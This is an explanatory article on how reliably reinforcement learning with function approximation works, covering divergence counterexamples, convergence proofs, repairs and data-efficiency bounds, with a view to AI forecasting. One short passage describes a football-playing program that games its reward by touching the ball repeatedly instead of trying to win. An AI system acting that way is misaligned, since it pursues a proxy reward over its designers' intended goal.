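# How reliably reinforcement learning works with function approximation, and what this has meant for forecasts of AI progress

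## What function approximation is, and why its reliability matters to forecasters

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions bring more reward. If the problem is small, the system can keep a table with one entry for every situation it might meet. Large problems have too many situations for a table, so engineers instead use a function with adjustable parameters, today nearly always a neural network. This is called function approximation. Programs that play Go and video games above human level depend on it, and developers now also use RL to train language models to reason. However, researchers have had worked examples since the 1990s in which function approximation makes learning go badly wrong.

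How often RL with function approximation fails matters to anyone forecasting AI progress. If it works with almost any large network, progress depends mostly on compute and the supply of training tasks, and forecasters can measure both and extrapolate. If it often fails, progress on each new kind of task has to wait until someone finds a method that works, and the timing of such discoveries is much harder to predict than that of hardware purchases. RL might also work only after skilled people have spent months finding the right settings. In that case their labour is the bottleneck, and forecasters have to estimate how much of it AI systems could take over.

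Theory does not settle the matter. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on RL in games whose preface dates from 2020, describes a comprehensive theory of deep RL (RL with many-layered neural networks) as future work. Informed opinion has not been a reliable guide either. Plaat recalls that before 2013 researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and that specialists in computer games expected grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years away when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016.

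### A corridor with one reward

This section introduces the vocabulary with a task small enough to solve by hand, which Murphy (2025) uses for the same purpose in *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner starts in one of the three middle squares of a column of five and moves up or down one square at a time. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the learner reaches the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

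The *state* is the learner's current situation, here the square it occupies, and the two *actions* are up and down. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The best policy in this task is to move down everywhere. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0, only the very next reward counts, so the learner can't use the numbers to choose an action until it is next to the goal. With γ at 1, moving up from the centre square is worth as much as moving down, since the learner can come back for the reward later. With γ at 0.9, the shorter route is worth more because the reward comes sooner.

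A *value function* gives the total discounted reward to expect from a state under some policy:

V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The middle squares are numbered 1 to 3 from the top. Under the policy "always down", with γ at 0.9, square 3 has a value of 1, square 2 has 0.9 and square 1 has 0.81.

One way to learn these values from experience is to play every episode to its end and average the totals, which researchers call Monte Carlo estimation. Temporal-difference learning makes an adjustment after every single step instead:

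V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s, r is the reward for the move, and η (eta) is the step size. The sum r + γV(s′) is the target, and the expression in square brackets is the gap between the target and the current estimate. Suppose the learner's estimate for square 3 is already correct at 1, its estimate for square 2 is still 0, and η is 0.5. The learner moves from square 2 to square 3 and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the gap is 0.9 and the estimate for square 2 rises by half of that, to 0.45. The next time the learner makes this move, the gap is 0.45 and the estimate rises to 0.675. Each further move halves the remaining gap.

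The target in that calculation contained another estimate. If the estimate for square 3 had been wrong, the estimate for square 2 would have moved towards a wrong number. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called *bootstrapping*. It is attractive because information about a reward spreads backwards without the learner having to replay whole episodes. In Murphy's worked run of the corridor, with a step size of 1, the reward affects the estimate for square 3 in the first episode, square 2 in the second and square 1 in the third.

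Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. It moves each estimate toward a target equal to the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state. Because this target assumes the best next action whatever the learner actually does, Q-learning can learn about the best policy while the learner explores at random.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that were followed by high reward more probable. In their simplest form they need no value estimates, but each adjustment then relies on a noisy sample of outcomes. To reduce this noise, a system can learn a value function, called a *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic's estimates serve as a baseline, and the policy shifts towards actions that did better than estimated.

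### When the table no longer fits

A table for the corridor needs three values, or six if each action has its own. A screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can show about 10³⁰¹⁰ different pictures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of twenty words, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing such a table is arguably less of an obstacle than filling it. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that filling the table would also take time and data, and that in many tasks of interest almost every state the learner meets is new to it. The learner has to act on what it learned in other, similar states.

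Shared parameters make this possible. In the corridor example, a single parameter w can replace the table, so that the estimate for each square is w times the square's number. The learner then changes w instead of a table entry. The change is the step size times the gap times the square's number, which is how strongly that square's estimate responds to w. In this example, w starts at 0.30, the step size is 0.1, and the learner makes two updates. The first follows a move from square 3 into the goal, where the target is 1. The second follows a move from square 1 to square 2, where the target is 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.594.

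| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Start (w = 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After the update at square 3 (w = 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| After the update at square 1 (w = 0.356) | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.07 |

The update at square 3 improved all three estimates, including two for squares the learner had not visited. Nothing can be learned on a large problem without this kind of generalization. The update at square 1 improved the estimates for squares 1 and 2 but pushed the estimate for square 3 to 1.07, which is more than any policy could earn because the task's only reward is 1. Sutton and Barto state that, in general, when states far outnumber parameters, making one state's estimate more accurate invariably makes others less accurate.

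### The deadly triad

Networks that classify photographs also share parameters, but their training seldom diverges like this, partly because a photograph's label stays fixed while the network learns. In the corridor, the update that moved square 1 towards a target of 0.594 also raised the estimate for square 2, which raised the target to 0.642. The gap between square 1's estimate and its target grew from 0.264 to 0.285, although the update was meant to close it. In Murphy's formal version of this point, the temporal-difference update does not follow the slope of any fixed measure of error, even though it looks like gradient descent, the standard way to train a network by taking steps that reduce such a measure. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, among the subject's practical pitfalls, the assumption that convergence with tables carries over to neural networks.

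Whether such an error grows or fades depends on where the next updates fall. A learner that follows "always down" passes through square 3 in every episode, and the real reward of 1 there corrects w. If the data instead come from a behaviour that often moves from square 1 to square 2 but rarely makes the last move into the goal, this correction is rare. Learning about one policy from data produced by another policy, or by an older version of the same policy, is called *off-policy learning*.

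Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. When a method combines all three, its value estimates can grow without bound, and researchers have built very small problems in which this happens. A method that uses only two of them can avoid this instability.

Sutton and Barto consider whether any of the three could be given up. Function approximation has to stay, because large problems are impossible without it. Bootstrapping can be dropped, but learning then takes more computation and usually a good deal more data. Off-policy learning is the easiest to give up on a single task, but they argue that a powerful system would need it to learn many things at once from one stream of experience. Quite a few engineers have kept all three. The best-known case is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games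 from the screen image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains that DQN combines all three because it approximates values with a neural network and uses one-step Q-learning, which is off-policy and relies on bootstrapped targets.

DQN does use two techniques that bear on the problem. *Experience replay* stores past transitions (a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed) and samples them at random for later updates. The network can then reuse each transition many times, and it no longer trains on long runs of nearly identical frames. However, older versions of the policy produced much of the stored data, so learning is more off-policy than it would be without replay. A *target network* is an older copy of the value network that supplies the targets and is refreshed only at intervals. In the corridor, it would hold square 1's target at 0.594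 until the next refresh, so updates to the value network could not change the target in the meantime.

Murphy calls the target network a heuristic solution, though some theory now supports it. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) motivates such theory by noting that Q-learning has a well-documented case of divergence with linear function approximation (estimates that are weighted sums, about the simplest kind), while DQN has had great success in practice with a far more complicated approximator. The deadly triad can therefore cause divergence, but forecasters can't infer from its name how often it does.

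### Four meanings of "reliable"

"Reliable" can mean at least four things when applied to RL with function approximation, so two researchers can give opposite answers about whether it is reliable and both be right. *Stability* means the estimates stay bounded and settle. *Data sufficiency* means a feasible amount of experience is enough. *Repeatability* means a result recurs when the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run), the hyperparameters (settings chosen beforehand, such as the step size) or the task changes. *Scaling* means results improve with larger networks and more compute.

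These can occur separately even in the corridor with an ordinary table. Suppose every episode begins in square 1 and all estimates start at 0. Until the first reward arrives, the estimates are the same for both directions, so the learner moves at random, and a random walk from square 1 reaches the bottom before the top only one time in four. About 6 training runs in 100 will get through ten episodes without a reward. In those runs the estimates are stable at exactly 0 and the learner has learned nothing, while runs with other seeds are already well on the way to the best policy. If the corridor has 99 middle squares instead, the chance of reward falls to one in a hundred per episode, and about nine runs in ten see no reward in their first ten episodes. The main problem is then too little data rather than an unlucky seed.

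Real methods show the same mismatches. Murphy notes that policy gradients provably converge to a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) for many common kinds of policy, but the noise in their updates can make them slow, so their stability doesn't guarantee that they need little data. Agent57, an Atari system from 2020, exceeded human performance on all 57 games of the standard benchmark, but it needed 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A later system, MEME, needed only 200 million frames, or roughly 39 days, which suggests that much of Agent57's need for data came from its method rather than from the games.

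Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to converge if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably, but it cannot scale to a screen image. DQN plays from the screen without that guarantee. Murphy warns that RL results can vary so much that valid conclusions are hard to draw even with good code. One recommended precaution is to report the average of the middle half of the scores, so that a few extreme results don't determine the comparison.

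These distinctions matter to a forecast because spending more money fixes some of the failures much better than others. A laboratory can work around poor repeatability by training with ten random seeds and keeping the best result, which costs ten times as much. It can meet a large need for data where a simulator produces experience cheaply, as an Atari emulator does, but hardly where each trial occupies a robot for an hour or a customer for a week. If estimates diverge, more compute may only make them diverge sooner. A forecast that extrapolates from compute depends above all on scaling, because it assumes that the next, larger run will go better than the last without anyone inventing a new method.

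A system can have all four properties without learning the goal that its designers intended. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing program that earns extra reward for touching the ball, and so might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Such a program could be stable, need little data, perform consistently across seeds and improve with every increase in size, and each of these strengths would make it more reliable at touching the ball.

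## Proofs of when learning settles and when it diverges

In the corridor, one update pushed the estimate for square 3 above any possible reward, and later visits to the goal could lower it again. For simple approximators, mathematicians can work out exactly whether such corrections happen often enough for learning to settle. Examples with only two states and one adjustable weight can show both learning that settles and learning that diverges.

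### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised the example in the 1990s, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* uses it to build intuition. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of both states is 0. The learner uses a weight w to estimate the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, so both estimates would be correct if w were 0.

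Suppose the learner updates only state 1. The target is γ × 2w and the current estimate is w, so the gap is (2γ − 1)w. With a step size of η, each update adds η(2γ − 1)w to the weight. If γ is above 0.5, this moves w away from 0. With γ at 0.99 and η at 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500.

Updates at state 2 pull w back, but only weakly. There the target is 1.98w and the estimate is 2w, so the gap is −0.02w. The estimate for state 2 responds to w twice as strongly as the estimate for state 1, which doubles the pull to −0.04w. With the same step size, each update multiplies w by 0.996. For small steps, it takes more than 0.98 / 0.04 = 24.5 updates at state 2 to outweigh one update at state 1. (With a step size as large as 0.1, compounding lowers the figure to about 23.3.)

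On-policy data supply these updates automatically. A learner that follows the process leaves state 1 once and then stays in state 2, so a run of 1,000 moves contains 999 updates at state 2, and w ends at about 2% of its starting size. A learner that samples both states equally gets only one correcting update for each update at state 1, when it needs 25. With equal sampling and small steps, w diverges for any γ above 5/6.

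Further updates only make the estimates worse, even though the process is deterministic and the correct answer is available, so this failure is not caused by noise or scarce data.

### Baird's counterexample and Gordon's averages

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a counterexample in which learning diverges even though the learner has enough weights to represent any set of values. The failure therefore doesn't depend on having only one weight for two states. In the version in Sutton and Barto's textbook, six outer states all lead to a seventh, which leads to itself, and every reward is again 0. There are eight weights, one for each state and one that all the states share. The estimate for an outer state is twice its own weight plus the shared weight, and the estimate for the seventh state is its own weight plus twice the shared weight.

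It can still diverge if it updates all seven states equally often. If every weight starts at 1 except the seventh state's own weight, which starts at 10, the outer states' estimates are 3 and the seventh's is 12. With γ at 0.99, every state has a target of 11.88, so the gap between target and estimate is 8.88 for each outer state and −0.12 for the seventh. In each round, six updates raise the shared weight a lot and one lowers it slightly. The shared weight counts double in the seventh state's estimate, so the outer states' target rises too.

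In the same year, Geoffrey Gordon identified a class of approximators that avoid the problem. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) describes them as nonexpansive averages. Each one stores values at some reference points and estimates every other state as a weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to at most 1. If two sets of stored values differ by at most 5 anywhere, the averages also differ by at most 5. Bootstrapping multiplies the largest difference by γ, so the procedure shrinks differences at every step and settles on a single answer.

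The linear estimate in the two-state example extrapolates rather than averages, since any rise at state 1 produces a rise twice as large at state 2. The drawback of Gordon's class is that its approximators can't extrapolate. An average can never exceed the largest stored value, so the approximator needs reference points near every region that matters, and large problems have many such regions.

### The 1997 theorem on linear learning

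Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that on-policy data are enough for any linear approximator, extrapolating or not, as long as the learner is estimating the values of one unchanging policy. For a process with finitely many states, they assumed the following:

- The process can get from every state to every other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle, so each state has a positive long-run frequency of visits.
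- None of the features (the fixed numbers that describe a state, such as the 1 and 2 above) is a weighted sum of the others.
- The step sizes never increase, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite. A step size of 1/t at update t qualifies, but a constant 0.1 doesn't.
- The updates follow one endless run of the process.

Under these conditions the weights converge, with probability 1, to a single limit.

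The proof measures the distance between two sets of estimates by squaring the difference at each state and weighting it by how often the process visits that state. Bootstrapping multiplies this distance by at most γ. The learner then has to fit the new targets with the features it has, and a best fit never increases the distance if it uses the same weighting. Together, these steps bring the estimates closer to the limit. If the data visit states at different frequencies, the fit uses a different weighting and may stretch the distance by more than bootstrapping shrinks it. In the extreme case, a learner that sees only state 1 has to raise its estimate for state 2 to 3.96w to match its target of 1.98w for state 1.

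The two-state process falls outside the theorem because it never returns to state 1, but it would fit if state 2 led back to state 1 half the time. The process would then visit state 2 twice as often as state 1. The average target at state 2 would drop to 1.485w, and an average update there would pull w back by 1.03w instead of 0.04w (before multiplying by the step size). Two such updates would pull w back by 2.06w, more than the push of 0.98w from state 1. The ratio of 24.5 was particular to the original process, but in every process the theorem covers, the process's own visiting frequencies supply enough correction.

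Convergence doesn't make the limit accurate. The theorem comes with a bound on the error:

error at the limit ≤ (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ) × error of the best possible fit

Here λ (lambda), which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how much the learner bootstraps. At λ = 0 it bootstraps after every step, as in all the examples above, and at λ = 1 it uses only the actual rewards. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 1 at λ = 1, about 11 at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and 100, so at λ = 0 the bound is uninformative once the best fit is off by 1, because it then allows an error of 100.

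This bound is probably too pessimistic. In a footnote, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with a tighter one, which at λ = 0 is 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7.1. An error seven times the minimum can still change which action looks best. Less bootstrapping gives a better guarantee, but *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, points to many experiments in which values of λ below 1 led to significantly faster learning.

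They also showed that one-step learning can diverge when states are sampled at frequencies that differ from the process's own long-run frequencies. For any such mismatch, there is some process with those long-run frequencies, and some linear approximator, for which it diverges. They constructed a smooth nonlinear approximator that diverges even on on-policy data, though they called it "somewhat contrived" and left open whether an ordinary neural network could also diverge.

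The theorem also concerns the values of a fixed policy, whereas the policy that Q-learning evaluates changes whenever its estimates do. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) gives conditions under which linear Q-learning converges when a fixed policy gathers the data, and describes convergence in general as a long-open question. Wang cites recent analysis according to which standard linear Q-learning may stay bounded but never converge.

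### Changing the update

Baird proposed a repair along with his counterexample. His *residual gradient* method minimises the squared gap, accounting for how the target moves with the estimate. At state 1 in the two-state example, the gap is 0.98w, and the slope of half its square is 0.98² × w, or about 0.96w. Stepping down that slope multiplies w by 0.904 per update instead of 1.098. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), residual gradient methods are guaranteed to reach a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear approximators and off-policy data.

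Baird showed that the residual method can learn slowly, despite its guarantee. At state 2, the gap is −0.02w and the slope is 0.0004w, so a residual update shrinks w by 0.004%, against 0.4% for an ordinary update. Where a state and its successor have nearly the same features, the residual method can be a hundred times slower. Baird also proposed *residual algorithms*, a larger class that includes both kinds of update as special cases. He presented this class as able to keep the guarantee without losing the speed.

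Random transitions create another problem. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that a single observed next state gives an unbiased target, but the squared gap between the estimate and that target is biased. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one successor worth 0 and another worth 1. Even with perfect estimates, the observed gap is never 0, and a learner that minimises its square can reduce it by moving its estimates for the two successors closer together than their true values. Removing the bias takes two independent samples of the next state from the same starting point. A simulator that can return to a saved state can provide them, but a log of past events normally can't.

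*Gradient temporal-difference* methods instead minimise only the part of the gap that the features can express. They keep a second set of weights to estimate its average, so one sample at a time is enough, but this second set needs its own step size. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, report that two such methods, GTD2 and TDC, remain stable off-policy where ordinary linear learning may diverge. In 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* described fixes of this type as mostly limited to linear approximation and not widely adopted.

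A more serious problem is that these methods converge to the solution that ordinary learning would reach if it were stable, and when learning is off-policy, that solution can be very inaccurate. *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) gives an example with three states, whose correct values are 1, 2.2 and 1.05, and two features that can represent those values to within 0.0001. The third state receives 44% of the updates, and the split of the rest between the other two is varied. As the second state's share of that remainder approaches about 10% or 81%, the error of the solution grows without limit.

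Emphatic temporal-difference learning multiplies the update at each state by a weight that grows with how much the estimates for earlier states depend on that state. This makes off-policy data act like on-policy data. In the two-state example with equal numbers of updates at both states and γ at 0.99, an update at state 2 gets on average 199 times the weight of one at state 1, well above the 24.5 needed for convergence. The method can't help if the data never include state 2, because there is then no update to enlarge.

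The weights are hard to find on a large problem, which Manek and Kolter call the main obstacle to wider use of the method. One algorithm, COF-PAC, learns the weights by temporal-difference learning alongside the values, and relies on regularisation to make both settle. Manek and Kolter constructed a case in which COF-PAC reaches the right values without regularisation and arbitrarily wrong ones with it.

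### Changing the targets or the network

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* finds that using a target network alone slows the divergence in the two-state example but doesn't stop it. Between refreshes, updates at state 1 pull w towards 1.98 times its value at the last refresh. If the learner refreshes the target every 100 updates, w roughly doubles over that period instead of growing 11,500-fold. After ten refreshes, it has grown more than 900-fold.

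Proofs of convergence with target networks also rely on other techniques. Wang reports that Chen and colleagues combined a target network with truncation, which caps the estimates, and so obtained guarantees for linear Q-learning from a single run of experience. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* uses regularisation and extra projections, which return weights to a set range when they leave it. Manek and Kolter tested the paper's bound on the final error on their three-state process. They put the error it allows at about 2,000 times the error from guessing 0 everywhere, and at 8 times in a second example. The bound is correct in both cases, but it doesn't rule out a useless result. Target networks also slow learning, because the learner spends much of its time updating towards outdated targets.

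*Regularisation* in its usual form, the ℓ2 penalty, pulls every weight towards 0 in proportion to its size. If c is the strength of the penalty, the update at state 1 becomes proportional to (0.98 − c)w, and w shrinks whenever c is above 0.98. This example favours the penalty because the correct weight happens to be 0. Suppose instead that moving from state 1 to state 2 earns a reward of 1, so the correct values are 1 and 0. If the learner still updates only state 1 and c is above 0.98, it settles where 1 + 0.98w − cw = 0, that is, at w = 1/(c − 0.98).

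| Penalty c | Estimate for state 1 (correct: 1) | Estimate for state 2 (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | diverges | diverges |
| 1.0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10.0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Learning becomes stable with a penalty of 1.0, but it settles on an estimate of 100 in a task whose total reward is 1. Only a much stronger penalty brings the estimates down, and it does so by pushing both towards 0, whatever the correct values are.

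Manek and Kolter found the same problem in settings that look less artificial, where the data cover every state. In their three-state process, with updates split 5%, 5% and 90%, the error of the solution becomes arbitrarily large as the penalty approaches 0.0634. Engineers often try to avoid such points by setting a minimum penalty. But in some cases every penalty above the safe minimum does worse than guessing 0 everywhere, and for one choice of sampling frequencies every possible penalty does. A penalty that works for one set of frequencies can also fail for another, which matters in RL because the data change as the policy improves. They reproduced the pattern with neural networks on a nine-state process, so it isn't limited to linear estimates.

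*Layer normalisation* works on the network itself. For each input, it rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard average and spread. To explain why this might help, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, split the condition for stability into two parts. One part concerns off-policy data. With a single weight, it compares how strongly the estimates for the current and next states respond to that weight:

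γ × (response at next state) × (response at current state) − (response at current state)²

This part has to be negative when averaged over the data. If the two-state learner updates only state 1, it equals 0.99 × 2 × 1 − 1² = 0.98, the growth rate found earlier. Rescaling both features to the same size would change it to 0.99 × 1 × 1 − 1² = −0.01, and w would shrink. With only one feature, the learner could then no longer tell the states apart, but a real layer has many units and can still distinguish states by the pattern across them. The other part, which concerns nonlinearity, multiplies the gap by the curvature of the network's output, so it vanishes for linear estimates.

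Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation together with an ℓ2 penalty can control both parts, so that learning converges off-policy without a target network or replay. Their proof assumes that the weights stay inside a bounded region, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the data come from a fixed distribution or from a process that settles quickly into one. It also assumes activation functions with no kinks, which, strictly speaking, excludes the common ReLU. They tested their algorithm, PQN, on Baird's counterexample, and it converged where versions without normalisation failed.

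The theorem is consistent with the 2022 counterexamples, because it concerns stability and establishes much less about whether the resulting values are accurate. Gallici and colleagues remark that a learner can converge to incorrect estimates, and much of what Manek and Kolter demonstrated was large errors at convergence. Normalisation seems to be the most practical of these repairs, since it takes little compute and lets engineers remove other components.

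### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs have mostly relaxed technical conditions or extended the cases where learning is known to converge, without covering the way engineers train large networks. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2026) removes the requirement that no feature be a weighted sum of the others, which matters in practice because engineers rarely check for such redundancy. But Wang notes that results of this kind don't settle whether Q-learning converges.

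Wang's August 2026 theorem covers Q-learning and extends Gordon's idea to approximators with infinitely many coefficients. One operation turns the coefficients into value estimates and another turns updated estimates back into coefficients, and neither may increase the largest difference between two inputs. The learner sees a single run of experience from a fixed policy. Wang assumes that rewards are bounded, that the state space is bounded and closed, that average rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously, and that how often the policy visits each part of the state space settles quickly from any starting point. The main part of the estimation error then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, while the error from the approximator's limited form remains.

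Wang applies the result to a pretrained neural network whose features are frozen, so that only the output layer learns. This is closer to modern practice than a two-state example, but most deep RL systems learn the features and the values at the same time.

Successive observations in RL depend on one another, but many older proofs assumed that they don't. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, proved that the weights stay bounded despite this dependence if, among other conditions, the average update would bring them back towards 0 from very far away. A two-state learner that updates only state 1 violates this condition, because its average update pushes a large w further from 0. The theorem therefore helps only with methods whose average behaviour is already sound.

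Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, applied that theorem to a setting where performance is measured by average reward per step instead of a discounted total. They assumed that every state remains reachable and that the policy gathering the data sometimes takes every action the evaluated policy might take. Earlier proofs had also needed a separate step size for each state, based on a count of visits, which practitioners don't use. The new proof removes this requirement for on-policy learning, but for off-policy learning it needs one of three additional conditions, and they describe their account of that case as incomplete. These results apply only when the learned values are stored in a table. If off-policy learning still poses open problems in that case, a general theorem for large networks is presumably a long way off.

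### What a counterexample proves

The two-state process disproves the claim that one-step learning with linear estimates always works on off-policy data, and no later success can change that. But it doesn't show how often the method fails on real tasks. The stronger 1997 result has the same limitation. It proves that for every wrong set of sampling frequencies, there is some process on which learning diverges, but that process may be nothing like an engineer's actual task.

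A small change can stop the two-state example from diverging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* adds one more adjustable number, u, so that the estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and updates both states equally often. The estimates at first grow as if they were diverging, but then converge to 0. As u increases, the ratio between the two estimates falls from 2 towards 1, so an update at state 1 no longer pushes state 2's estimate so far above state 1's. Large networks have millions of such adjustable numbers, which may be why they often avoid divergence. But Baird's example shows that extra parameters don't guarantee convergence, and this two-state result is weak evidence about networks in general.

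In the journal paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their nonlinear example "a warning rather than a ban". The convergence theorems call for similar caution, because DQN meets almost none of their conditions, but failing them doesn't imply divergence. A forecaster who wants to know how often such systems diverge needs results from training runs on ordinary tasks.

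## Proofs about how much data is needed

A method that is guaranteed to converge can still be useless if it needs more experience than anyone could gather. With 10¹⁸ states, for example, Q-learning with a table would need 10¹⁸ visits just to see each state once. Function approximation is meant to remove the need to visit every state, so theorists have asked how much experience a learner needs if it already has a good approximator.

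In supervised learning, where a system trains on examples labelled with the right answers, a good approximator is enough to keep the amount of data needed manageable. If the labels are a weighted sum of d features, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with d (like d or d²), however many possible inputs there are. In RL, the amount of data needed can also depend on the *horizon* H, the number of steps in an episode. Polynomial growth in d and H is usually tolerable, but with exponential growth such as 2^H, each extra step doubles the data needed.

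### A tree with one reward

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially even with accurate features. The construction starts from a tree in which the learner repeatedly turns left or right. After 60 turns it reaches one of 2⁶⁰ end points, or leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The learner knows the layout of the tree but not which leaf has the reward. Each episode tests one leaf, so to find the reward with 90% probability the learner has to try about 90% of the leaves.

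The next step is to give every position in the tree a feature vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two different vectors is close to 0, while that of a vector with itself is 1. At each level, only one position lies on the path to the reward. If the weights for that level equal that position's vector, the linear estimate is 1 there and close to 0 everywhere else, which almost exactly matches the true values.

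This takes a modest number of features. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, about 800 × ln(n) features are enough to keep every error below 0.1 for n positions. The last column of the table assumes a million episodes per second.

| Turns | Features | Leaves | Time to try every leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11,100 | 1.0 million | 1 second |
| 40 | 22,200 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 60 | 33,300 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

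The features don't help because they fit every possible location of the reward equally well. Observing a 0 at one leaf rules out that leaf but gives no information about which of the others has the reward. A predictor that always outputs 0 has almost no average error on randomly chosen leaves, so it would count as a success in supervised learning, but it is no use for choosing a turn. Du and colleagues interpret the difficulty as a distribution mismatch, in which the learner doesn't know in advance which states need accurate estimates.

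They proved a similar result for methods that represent the policy directly. The best policy in the tree is a list of 60 turns, but a learner that has to discover the list from rewards has 2⁶⁰ possibilities to choose from. If it could watch an expert, one demonstration would be enough.

### Exactly linear values and fixed data

The proof depends on the tree's value estimates being slightly wrong. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) cites a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy for tasks with no randomness. If the best policy's values are exactly linear in d features, a suitable learner acts suboptimally at most d times, no matter how many episodes it plays.

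Weisz and colleagues proved that exact linearity isn't enough for efficient learning once the final rewards are random. In their construction, every state offers the same actions, whose number is exponential in d, and the same action is always best. A learner can try the actions one by one, or it can play other actions to the end of an episode, where the average reward depends slightly on which action is best. That dependence shrinks by a constant factor with each step of the horizon, so it soon becomes too small to detect through the noise in the reward. Any reliable method therefore needs a number of trials exponential in the smaller of d and H, even with a simulator that it can start from any state.

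This proof requires a very large number of available actions. The version that gives the main bound uses about e^((d−1)/128) actions, where d is the number of features. That is about 2,450 actions for 1,000 features and 9 × 10¹⁶ for 5,000. The proof therefore has little bearing on an Atari game, which has at most 18 actions. It seems more relevant to language models if a whole answer counts as one action.

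Learning from a fixed set of past data can be hard even with only two actions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that the value of every policy, not just the best one, is exactly linear in the features, and that the data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression works well when the horizon is 1. With a longer horizon, estimating the value of a policy can take a number of samples proportional to (d/2)^H, where d is the number of features and H is the horizon. For 20 features and 10 steps, that is about 10 billion, in a task with only a few hundred states.

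This happens because an error in the values for the last step enters the targets for the step before, where fitting the features can enlarge it, and it can grow again at each earlier step. The two-state example diverged for a related reason, but that example involved only one update rule, whereas this bound applies to every algorithm. Wang and colleagues conclude that efficient learning needs either data close to what the evaluated policy would produce or much stronger assumptions about the features. A system that keeps gathering new data with its current policy can meet the first requirement better than one that learns from a fixed log.

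### Conditions that make learning feasible

One sufficient condition is a *linear transition model*, in which the expected reward and the probability of every next state are weighted sums of the features. This rules out features that summarise how good an action is but not where it leads. The tree falls far short of this condition, because its last turn can lead to 2⁶⁰ different places and an exact linear model would need 2⁶⁰ features. Du and colleagues add that if the model is only approximate, its errors in the transition probabilities must be small when summed over all possible next states, not just individually.

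*Linear Bellman completeness* is a weaker condition. It requires that whenever the learner computes bootstrapped targets from a linear estimate, some linear estimate can match those targets exactly. The two-state example fails this condition because both states have a target of 1.98w, while their estimates must have a ratio of 1 to 2. According to *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026), completeness makes learning data-efficient if the data are varied enough, and without it a classical method that fits values backwards from the last step can diverge.

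A task can satisfy completeness with a small set of features and violate it with a larger one, so a larger approximator is not always safer. Adding features cannot worsen the best fit to the true values, but it also allows new estimates, and completeness requires the approximator to represent the targets computed from those too.

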